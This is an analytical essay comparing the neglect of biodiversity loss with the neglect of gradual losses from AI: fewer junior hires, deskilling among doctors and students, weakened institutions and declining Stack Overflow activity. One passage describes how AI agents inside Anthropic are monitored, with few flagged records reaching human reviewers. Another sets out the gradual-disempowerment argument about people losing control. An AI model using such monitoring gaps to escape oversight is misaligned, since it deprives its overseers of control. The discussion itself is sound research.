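Climate change is more likely than a war to take attention from biodiversity loss, because editors may treat the environment as one subject and give it a fixed amount of space. Veríssimo, MacMillan and colleagues (2014), in *Has Climate Change Taken Prominence over Biodiversity Conservation?*, looked for this effect in four American and four British newspapers from 1989 onwards, in scientific journals, and in the spending of two large funders.

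Biodiversity's share of newspaper articles stayed at about 0.51 per cent over two decades. Climate change first overtook biodiversity in 2005, and its typical share rose from 0.26 per cent before 2007 to 1.38 per cent afterwards. That increase was more than twice biodiversity's entire share, so most of the extra room for climate change must have come from other subjects. Biodiversity's share did not fall, as would be expected if climate news had driven out biodiversity news.

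Biodiversity coverage might have grown if climate change had not become such a big story, and the newspaper data can't rule that out. The counts also depend on the search terms. Veríssimo and colleagues counted an article as biodiversity coverage if it contained "conservation" and at least one of six other words, such as "wildlife" or "environment". This would include an article about energy conservation that mentioned the environment. The broader search may be why they found biodiversity ahead until 2005, whereas Legagneux and colleagues found the two subjects level until 2000. In both counts, the gap grew because climate coverage rose.

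The pattern is similar in scientific journals, where the share of papers on biodiversity grew slowly throughout, while the share on climate change grew six times as fast after 2006 as before. In 2010, only 0.03 per cent of papers covered both subjects, compared with 0.35 per cent for biodiversity alone and 0.49 per cent for climate change alone. This small overlap is evidence against some conservationists' suspicion that biologists were recasting their work as climate research to attract interest.

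The evidence from funders is mixed:

| Typical share of annual funding | Climate change | Biodiversity |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 4.52% | 0.06% |
| US National Science Foundation | rose to 8.11% by 2010 | 0.65% from 2004 |

The World Bank gave climate change about 75 times as much funding as biodiversity, but neither share showed a trend. The bank therefore favoured climate projects all along and did not move money to them as they became popular. At the National Science Foundation, biodiversity's share grew until 2004 and then stopped. Veríssimo and colleagues take this as a sign that climate change may be overshadowing biodiversity. But climate change's share had been rising steadily since the 1980s, so that rise doesn't explain why biodiversity's share stopped growing when it did.

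If climate change isn't drawing attention away from biodiversity loss, it might help bring attention to it. Veríssimo and colleagues recommend that conservationists use the interest in climate change to win support for policies that serve both aims. Their example is REDD+, an international programme meant to keep carbon in forests and benefit wildlife and local people. Caro (2022), in *An inconvenient misconception*, objects that concern about the climate has already distorted conservation by making climate change look like the main threat to wildlife. This worry is reasonable, since farming and fishing have so far done more damage than climate change. Saving a forest may help both the climate and the monkeys that live there, but climate policy doesn't stop rats from eating seabirds' eggs on an island.

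Biodiversity coverage may even have grown alongside climate coverage. Schleiffer, Cooke and colleagues (2025), in *News on Biodiversity?*, searched the websites of major news outlets in nine European countries and got more results for "biodiversity" from 2022 than from 2010 in every country. The Guardian's results rose from 490 to 2,420. These counts exaggerate the growth, because many articles from 2010 are no longer online, and the counts don't show that climate news caused it. But they don't support the idea that editors cut biodiversity stories to make room for climate stories.

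Displacement also can't explain why climate change came to get more coverage than biodiversity loss. If two subjects with equal coverage compete for the same space, something else must put one of them ahead.

### Two panels, 24 years apart

Climate change had a permanent scientific panel long before biodiversity did. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. In 1992, governments opened both the climate treaty and the biodiversity treaty for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, but they had no similar panel for biodiversity. Scientists published a Global Biodiversity Assessment in 1995 and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment in 2005, but neither was part of a regular series. Governments founded IPBES, modeled on the IPCC, in 2012. It also has fewer resources than the IPCC, according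 to Legagneux and colleagues.

A permanent panel can give journalists a series of reports to compare and experts to call. The IPCC also shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, the former American vice-president. But it had existed for twelve years before climate coverage pulled ahead of biodiversity coverage, so founding a panel was not enough to attract attention. Legagneux and colleagues note that media interest in climate change grew only 10 to 15 years after the IPCC began, and suggest that interest in biodiversity could follow.

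With the same delay, coverage of biodiversity should start to climb between 2022 and 2027. The record attention to the 2024 summit in Cali fits that prediction, but the near-zero counts in six countries up to 2025 do not. The prediction is also weak because it assumes that a delay observed once will happen again. Biodiversity was on the political agenda before climate change, as Legagneux and colleagues acknowledge, so it did not simply start later.

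### Kyoto and the spotted owl

Arguments over who should pay to limit warming fit the dates better. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, rich countries agreed to numerical limits on their emissions, which threatened to raise the cost of fuel and electricity. In March 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not ratify it. Other governments worked to bring the protocol into force without the United States, and succeeded in February 2005. Over the same period, climate coverage moved ahead of biodiversity coverage in both newspaper counts.

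The United States also resisted the biodiversity treaty. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it in Rio in 1992, which was major news. President Bill Clinton signed it a year later, but the Senate never voted on it, and the United States is still not a member. The treaty set no limits comparable to Kyoto's, so industries had much less to fight and journalists had much less to follow.

Climate change also produced a dispute about the science itself. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that about half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal weight to the views that humans were causing warming and that it was natural. Legagneux and colleagues think such coverage helped keep climate change in the news but also kept the public confused. Sceptics often promoted their publications with press releases claiming that climate scientists disagreed.

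This can't be the main reason for the gap in Britain. Maxwell Boykoff later found that British broadsheets from 2003 to 2006 largely reported the scientific consensus, yet the gap between climate and biodiversity coverage widened there much as it did in the United States. Conflict over energy policy is a more likely explanation, because British politicians and companies also argued about fuel taxes, wind farms and power stations even when they accepted the science.

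Biodiversity has had conflicts of this kind too. In 1990 the American government listed the northern spotted owl as threatened, and a court soon stopped much of the logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest where it lives. Loggers who feared for their jobs fought conservationists for years. Newspapers at the time gave biodiversity and climate change equal space, and the count of articles included "endangered species" as a search term. The owl may help explain why biodiversity got so much coverage in the early 1990s, though nobody seems to have checked how many of the articles were about it.

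Both issues cause conflict, but climate change causes more, so conflict remains a possible explanation for the gap. Disputes about wildlife usually involve one industry in one region, such as loggers in Oregon or lobster fishers in New England, and fade once they are settled. Disputes about energy concern almost every voter's bills and return whenever a government proposes a tax, a pipeline or a treaty. This could also explain why so many peaks in climate coverage coincided with UN conferences, where governments argue about these costs.

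The evidence is still circumstantial, because climate change also had annual summits, a famous campaigner in Gore and growing scientific certainty in these years, and no study separates their effects from that of conflict. The EU's Nature Restoration Law, which farmers' groups and conservative parties fought bitterly, would be a useful test. In June 2024 the Austrian environment minister, Leonore Gewessler, voted for it against her chancellor's wishes, and the law passed. If conflict attracts coverage, the number of articles about biodiversity should have risen during that fight and fallen once it ended.

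### The environmentalist's paradox

Biodiversity loss may get less attention than climate change because the public has its priorities roughly right. Legagneux and colleagues point out that people experience climate change directly, through damaged property, illness, death and forced migration, and that economists can easily put a price on these effects. Most people never notice any harm when a beetle species disappears.

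The history of human welfare seems to support this view. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment found that 15 of the 24 ecosystem services it examined were in decline, including pollination, fresh water and protection from natural hazards. Yet people in every major region were living longer and becoming richer and better educated. *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox* (Raudsepp-Hearne et al., 2010) examines four possible explanations for this mismatch.

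Suppose villagers drain a marsh to grow rice. They eat better and earn more, but lose the marsh's fish and clean water, and its ability to absorb floods. There are four ways to explain why they seem better off:

- They are worse off in ways that nobody has measured.
- The rice is worth more to them than everything the marsh provided.
- They have built a flood wall and a water-treatment plant, so they no longer need the marsh.
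- The flood that the marsh would have absorbed has not come yet.

Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues rejected the first explanation. The number of people in extreme poverty had fallen, and welfare was also rising in poor and mostly rural countries, where people depend most directly on nature. Natural disasters affected more people but killed fewer. Some measures got worse, such as the number of people displaced by war, but no credible global measure showed an overall decline.

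They found some support for the other three. Production of grain, meat and fish had grown faster than the population, which fits the idea that food matters most. Across countries, they found no link between human development and forest cover, pollution or the availability of water. They recognise that this is weak evidence that these things don't matter, because differences in government, schools and health care could easily hide an effect. A rich country can also import food and timber from places where the damage occurs.

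Technology has helped people use nature more efficiently, but they have used the savings to exploit more of it. On delayed harm, Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues saw a growing risk that ecosystems would reach tipping points and stop providing several services at once, but could not say when.

The public's low attention is easier to defend if food or technology explains the paradox, but it could be a serious mistake if the harm is only delayed. Past welfare figures can't show which explanation is right, because people would be doing well so far under all three. The figures also don't show that losing species did no harm, since people might have become even better off with healthier ecosystems.

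The paradox also can't explain on its own why biodiversity loss gets less attention than climate change, because human welfare rose while the planet warmed, just as it rose while ecosystems declined. Lower stakes would explain the gap only if people expected less harm from losing species than from warming, and the evidence that they do is poor. Europeans overwhelmingly call nature essential for health and food, and Legagneux and colleagues cite research in which species extinction provoked more intense fear and sadness than any consequence of global warming. But people can be sad about losing tigers without expecting the loss to make them poorer. A proper test would ask the same people how much damage they expect each problem to do to their own lives.

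Schleiffer and colleagues found that the share of biodiversity news articles appealing to human interests, such as food and medicine, rose from 40 to 50 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while the share appealing to the value of nature itself fell from 65 to 35 per cent. If readers neglected biodiversity mainly because they saw no danger to themselves, this change should gradually make them pay more attention, but the researchers did not study how readers responded.

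### Collapse as a security threat

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) makes an unusually stark case that the harm is still to come. It draws on a review of research and consultation with 81 experts to identify the ecosystems most important to Britain, including the Amazon and Congo rainforests, the northern forests of Russia and Canada, and the coral reefs of South East Asia. It concludes with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse, meaning an irreparable loss of function.

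They were much less sure about the timing. They saw a "realistic possibility" (about 40 to just under 50 per cent in British intelligence assessments) that some reefs and northern forests will start to collapse from 2030 and rainforests from 2050, but they had low confidence in these dates. Britain imports 40 per cent of its food, and they thought it unlikely that the country could keep its food supply secure if such collapses made countries compete for food.

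The document describes a reasonable worst case and is explicitly not a scientific report. It expresses high confidence about the damage to ecosystems, moderate confidence about the harm to people and less confidence about the resulting threats to security. In its example from Central America, coffee harvests failed because of a plant disease followed by drought and flooding, which drove farmers to migrate. This shows how a bad harvest can lead to migration, but not that a loss of species caused the harvest to fail. The document also lists climate change among the causes of ecosystem collapse, so much of the predicted harm would result from both climate change and biodiversity loss.

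Even so, governments plan for wars and pandemics that have less than a 40 per cent chance of happening, so uncertainty about the timing is not a good reason to ignore the risk. The assessment weakens the claim that low public attention is justified, but it can't show that biodiversity loss will do as much harm as climate change.

The public also had little chance to consider the assessment. The British government published only a shortened version of the Joint Intelligence Committee's text, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New environmental intelligence assessment points to catastrophic security risks*. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says the government released it quietly in January 2026, after the prime minister's office had reportedly delayed publication from the previous October. *Biodiversity loss poses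 national security threat, new government report finds*, in the student magazine The Oxford Scientist, adds that the release followed a freedom of information request and that officials had reportedly found the conclusions "too negative". Parliament scheduled a debate on the assessment for 3 September, more than seven months after its release, according to the House of Commons Library's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026).

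If people expect little harm from species loss, that may be partly because they seldom hear about it. Low expectations of harm would then be both a cause and a result of low attention.

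## What is known about human roles, skills and institutions giving way to AI?

Conservationists have decades of bird counts, but most evidence on what people are losing to AI dates from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers have measured changes in hiring, a few skills and the use of one large website. The broader claim that institutions will gradually stop serving people is still a forecast.

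### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched employment figures come from ADP, an American company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure" to AI, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do.

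From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Few of these young people lost a job. Their numbers fell because firms hired fewer young people. Resignations and dismissals have become rarer since 2022, at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Employment across all ages rose by about 6 per cent in the sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses.

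The best reason to suspect AI is that employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI model Claude, but showed no such pattern in occupations where they mostly work through tasks with its help. Higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously produce this difference. The comparison relies on usage data published by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

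The main reason for doubt is education. This table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between the occupations:

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
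| All three | 8.0 |

The last figure could reflect anything from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for the exposed occupations. Adjusting for education may also remove part of a real effect, because if AI is good at the textbook knowledge that firms used to hire graduates for, graduates are the people it would affect. But graduates may have had a few bad years for some other reason. The most and least exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team's own summary, says nobody can yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

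European figures are also mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen by 14 per cent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000, according to ifo Institute figures in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8 per cent. But Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work, examined all 27 EU countries and found no disproportionate effect on the young. The hiring rate for young people fell from 17.9 to 15.9 per cent between 2022 and 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2 to 8.9 per cent, a slightly larger proportional drop. Eurofound mainly looked at people aged 15 to 29 as one group, so its averages could hide a fall among those just starting their careers.

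### Remote work as a rival explanation

Firms may also be hiring fewer beginners because so many employees now work from home. New staff learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers find them harder to supervise remotely. Remote work spread through much the same occupations as AI did. Financial analysts and software developers, for example, can work from home and use a chatbot in their jobs, while carpenters can do less of either.

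Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they considered AI alone, a large increase in exposure (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from chance.

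The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The economist Joshua Mask also found that new workers earn less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

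Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap they had found fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of hiring up to 2025, and they say their results don't rule out a strong effect of AI on the labour market. The ADP figures used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in work and run to June 2026, by which time AI models were much better. Remote work probably explains a good part of the early decline, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the American gap kept widening years after the pandemic, unless its effects build up slowly.

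One comment in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining hiring* calls remote work "a much more manageable problem", because firms could redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring.

Payroll companies and statistics offices are best placed to notice when firms hire fewer beginners. A graduate who gets no reply to an application can't tell whether the firm hired someone else or dropped the post, and the people already working there keep their jobs. The loss may be fairly mild if young people find work elsewhere, and their employment did grow in occupations less exposed to AI. But people learn their trade in their first jobs, so a firm that stops hiring beginners may later run short of experienced staff.

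### AI research at Anthropic

Employment figures don't measure how much of the work within a job has passed to machines. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of the task under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

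Anthropic calculated these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its product is capable, though it says it plans to bring in independent evaluators. The index measures shares of work, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a job. A researcher who used to write code may now supervise ten programs that write it, and may get much more done.

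Supervising AI is itself a role that people can partly give up. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, ran on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity for review each week, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Automatic checks may well catch more than tired employees would. But Anthropic acknowledges that handing over more of the work could make AI systems harder for people to understand and control.

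Outsiders can't observe this shift directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says public tests measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up AI development, so that evidence has to come from inside the companies. Employees see the change every day, but the public learns only what the employees or companies choose to report.

### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. One of the few direct measurements of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Finding more adenomas reduces the patient's risk of later cancer.

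Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

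The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. But nobody assigned patients at random to the earlier or later period, and three months is a short time, so the season or the mix of patients could account for some of the difference. The number of procedures, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have led doctors to miss more.

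In the same study, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the later procedures, still below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved without it in the earlier period. In randomised trials, the software generally raises detection. If it also did so in Poland, something besides lost skill probably changed between the two periods.

There is not yet a good replication of the Polish study, the only one in which *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among doctors. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial, is not an exact replication because it measures the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Researchers also don't know why detection might fall. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* mentions changes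 in focus or in where doctors look as possible reasons. A habit of waiting for the software to mark the screen might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

Even if the deskilling is real, patients could be better off overall. If a doctor finds fewer adenomas alone but more with AI, patients are worse off only when the software is missing or wrong. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, the software mostly helps doctors find very small growths, and no long-term studies show that this prevents deaths. The software also leads doctors to remove 39 per cent more growths of a type that is usually harmless.

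If a doctor missed an adenoma, neither the doctor nor the patient would know. Hospital or national registry records could show a falling detection rate, but only if doctors still did some procedures without AI and the records identified which ones. Once every examination uses AI, nobody can measure how well doctors would do alone.

### Learning to program

The Polish doctors may have lost a skill they already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether AI also stops people from learning a new one. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

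Participants who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check a machine's work. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too little to distinguish from chance, because some participants spent a long time writing questions to it.

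How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain things did about as well as people without it, while those who let it write the code did much worse. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would last after a year at work.

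Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier mathematics experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). They gave some students an ordinary chatbot for practice problems and others a version that offered hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent, but in a later exam without it, those students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had a chatbot. The version with hints raised practice marks even more and largely avoided the lower exam marks.

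Both experiments assigned the assistant at random, so they are stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study that AI can reduce a skill. They also show that the loss can be avoided, at least when a teacher controls the software.

Learners are badly placed to notice that they have learned less. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had. An examiner who takes the chatbot away can detect the problem, and so might a senior programmer who asks a new colleague to explain faulty code. Whether the loss matters depends on the skill. Few people regret that they can't work out square roots by hand, and a programmer who needs Trio once may lose nothing by letting AI handle it. The loss is more serious when people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

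### Institutions that need people

Losses of work and skill could also weaken people's control over the institutions they live under. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power or even wanting to. In its account, governments, economies and cultures serve people because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people's work. People can withhold that work, as when workers strike, officials refuse an order or soldiers decline to shoot at a crowd.

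As AI gets better and cheaper, each firm or ministry has a reason to replace people with it, and those that hold back risk losing out to competitors. Each time an institution replaces someone, it also stops needing that person's cooperation. For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a practical reason to pay for schools and hospitals, because educated and healthy people earn more and pay more tax. If AI companies come to pay most of the tax, that reason weakens, even though every citizen can still vote.

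Losing influence in one area then makes it harder to resist losing it in another. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their money to lobby for laws that suit them. Governments can use AI to watch and persuade citizens. People who get their news, entertainment and company from AI may find it harder to organise against any of this. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control over their future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI takes over paid work and people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

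The early steps of the argument are plausible and partly observable. Firms replace people when it saves money, and a few are hiring fewer beginners in jobs that AI can do. But total employment has held up in the American payroll data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little effect on base pay. Most workers therefore don't seem to have lost bargaining power yet. The later steps are predictions about technology that does not exist.

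*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will improve without interruption while people steadily lose influence. This is a real weakness, because people who lose their incomes also buy less and may elect politicians who tax or restrict AI. Governments could slow the process long before it became irreversible. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition between countries makes any one government reluctant to do so.

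People have sometimes kept their influence without doing the work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. Norway gets a large income from oil and remains a democracy, although some other oil states have used the money to avoid answering to their citizens. These examples show that institutions don't abandon people as soon as they stop needing their labour. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because pensioners live in societies that still depend on working people, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its oil.

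Another objection is that AI systems could act on people's behalf. If they reliably did what their users wanted, everyone could have an adviser to read new laws and spot when a company was taking advantage of them. This would help people vote and complain more effectively. It would be less help to a worker whose employer no longer needs her, because even with good advice she couldn't put pressure on the employer by threatening to strike.

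No single office would see the whole process. A finance ministry could track the share of tax that comes from wages, and statisticians already publish the share of national income that goes to workers. A fall in either share would fit the argument but not prove it, because globalisation and weaker unions can have the same effect. Some might welcome part of the change, because people could leave dull or dangerous jobs if machines did the work and everyone had a good income.

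### Courts, universities and newspapers

The American law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, believe the damage is much closer. They define institutions by their shared rules and values, so a court or university does more than produce judgments or graduates. Its members learn from older colleagues, argue about decisions and take responsibility for them. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise by doing the work through which people acquire it, cuts out the discussion in which they might object, and leaves them with less practice in dealing with one another. For example, a judge who adopts a machine's recommendation may be unable to give the real reasons for a ruling.

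Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* argues that, in most cases, AI damages these institutions while working exactly as its makers intended, rather than through misuse. The paper calls current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with courts and universities as they are supposed to work, while many real ones are slow, expensive or unfair. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect advice from a chatbot and no advice at all. Perlman wants people to judge each use of AI separately. He also disclosed that Claude helped draft his reply.

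Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the law journal Jotwell in April 2026, thinks Perlman's question partly misses the point, because Hartzog and Silbey are concerned with the relationships inside institutions as well as the results. But he thinks AI is speeding up a decline in institutions that had already begun. Public trust in them had been falling for years, and many of their own members had stopped respecting their rules.

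Hartzog and Silbey give good reasons to worry about particular uses of AI, such as automated legal decisions, but they go far beyond what they can show when they write of a "death sentence". Experiments with programmers and school students support their point about expertise, though the school students learned almost normally when the chatbot only gave hints. Nobody has measured whether courts or universities that use more AI lose more of their authority. People who work there, such as a law clerk whose judge no longer asks for a second opinion, are the most likely to notice such a loss.

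### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that posting there fell by about 25 per cent in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Activity was already declining, so they compared the site with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

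ChatGPT seems to have displaced useful contributions to the site as well as simple or repetitive questions. Experienced users posted less, as did beginners. The votes that posts received also did not improve, though the remaining posts should have been better on average if ChatGPT had replaced only simple or repetitive questions.

The change may be a clear gain for the person asking, since a chatbot replies within seconds and answers questions that others have already asked. But the answer is private, so nobody else can use it and other programmers can't correct it, as they could on a public site. AI companies have also trained their models on such sites, so they too could suffer if people stop writing there.

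The decline does not seem to affect every community equally. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024), Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found that visits and questions fell at Stack Overflow, but activity in Reddit's programming groups did not. They think stronger social ties may have protected the Reddit groups. This fits Hartzog and Silbey's emphasis on relationships, but suggests that AI does not necessarily destroy those relationships.

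Anyone can detect the change at Stack Overflow because its posts are public and dated. But when an office trainee asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, the missed conversation usually leaves no record.

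## Which explanations for the neglect of biodiversity apply to losses from AI?

Unlike the decline of wild species, AI is already a prominent public issue. But people may still overlook its slower effects, such as doctors or accountants becoming less able to work without it. To explain this neglect, a factor must obscure slow losses more than it obscures the accidents, layoffs and new products that already make the news, just as a factor that explains the neglect of biodiversity must obscure its loss more than it obscures climate change.

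A few writers have compared the two kinds of loss. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, treats a profession's expertise as a shared resource, like a pasture or a fishery. Each firm can save money by hiring experienced people whom other firms trained instead of training its own. Lovett thinks the resulting shortage would be harder to see than the depletion of a fishery or a forest, where catches fall or hillsides go bare. But the depletion of fisheries is harder to see than this suggests, and Pauly first described shifting baselines there. Lovett also makes clear that the depletion of whole professions is predicted and that nobody has yet observed it.

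*Landscape Amnesia*, a page on the You On AI Field Guide site that lists Pauly's article as further reading, argues that a generation with less professional judgement can't miss what it never knew it had. The same site's *Cognitive Extinction Event* compares skills that never form with Bachman's warbler, an American songbird that died out because too few pairs bred. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes losses from technology as too gradual for people to notice until long afterwards. These analogies are not evidence that people fail to notice what they lose to AI.

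### A department that trains with AI

Suppose a hospital's radiology department has twelve specialists who look for cancer on scans. Each stays for twelve years, so one leaves and one joins every year. The hospital then buys AI software that marks suspicious areas. Current trainees finish their five years of training without it, but new trainees use it from their first week.

Suppose also that specialists who trained the old way find 90 of every 100 cancers when they work alone, those who trained with the software find 75, and both groups find 94 with its help. These are invented figures for the department as a whole:

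| Years after purchase | Specialists trained without AI | Cancers found with AI, per 100 | Cancers found without AI, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 94 | 90 |
| 5 | 12 | 94 | 90 |
| 11 | 6 | 94 | 82.5 |
| 17 | 0 | 94 | 75 |

The newer specialists in this department never acquired the skill, which medical educators call "never-skilling", so no individual has lost any skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from deskilling in the narrow sense, in which someone loses an ability they already had, and from "mis-skilling", in which people learn the wrong thing by accepting a machine's errors. A real department could have all three problems, or none if it trains people well.

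### Do people notice that they are losing a skill?

Lost contact works differently with AI, because a radiologist who uses it still looks at scans all day, whereas a child in a city may never see a skylark. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024), Macnamara, Berber and colleagues suggest that people don't notice their skills declining because they are still doing the job. A surgeon who has stopped operating knows she is out of practice, but one who operates with an AI assistant sees her patients recover and has no reason to wonder how she would manage alone. They offered this as a theory, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

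The best real example comes from an accounting firm in northern Europe, although its software was an ordinary program that followed set rules. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) gives a fuller account. In 2008 the firm bought a program to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. Accountants spread the cost of these assets over many years under complicated tax rules. Nobody noticed any errors in the program's work. The program could also show explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely used this feature. One of them recalled having "no worries whatsoever" about relying on the program.

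Seven years later the managers replaced the program with a general system that lacked its functions. They did not realise how much the accountants had come to depend on it. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why figures in the firm's balance sheets did not match. Nobody had entered certain differences in depreciation, because the old program had done this automatically and some of the staff had not known it was necessary. The firm had to bring in the program's makers to correct the reports.

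This is good evidence that both workers and managers can overlook a loss of skill for years. But it comes from interviews at one firm, mostly held after the problem was discovered, and nobody had tested the accountants before or after. Two of them had started at about the same time as the program and had never known the work in depth. The researchers found the case while studying something else, and they note that firms have good reason not to disclose such problems. Similar cases may therefore be more common than the published record suggests, though nobody knows how common.

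Experiments show that people who get help from AI tend to overestimate their own performance. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) studied a board game in which players try to hold as many of 64 discs as they can. In the assisted round, the 111 people who had an AI assistant averaged about 27 discs, compared with about 22 for the 100 who played without one. When everyone then played alone, those who had used the assistant had no reliable advantage but still rated their success more highly. This is evidence of misplaced confidence rather than an unnoticed loss, because they had not become worse at the game.

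*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two similar studies in which a total of 698 participants answered questions like those in American law school entrance tests. AI raised their scores by about three points in the first study, but participants overestimated their scores by about four points. People often overrate themselves without AI too, so AI may not have made them worse judges of their own performance.

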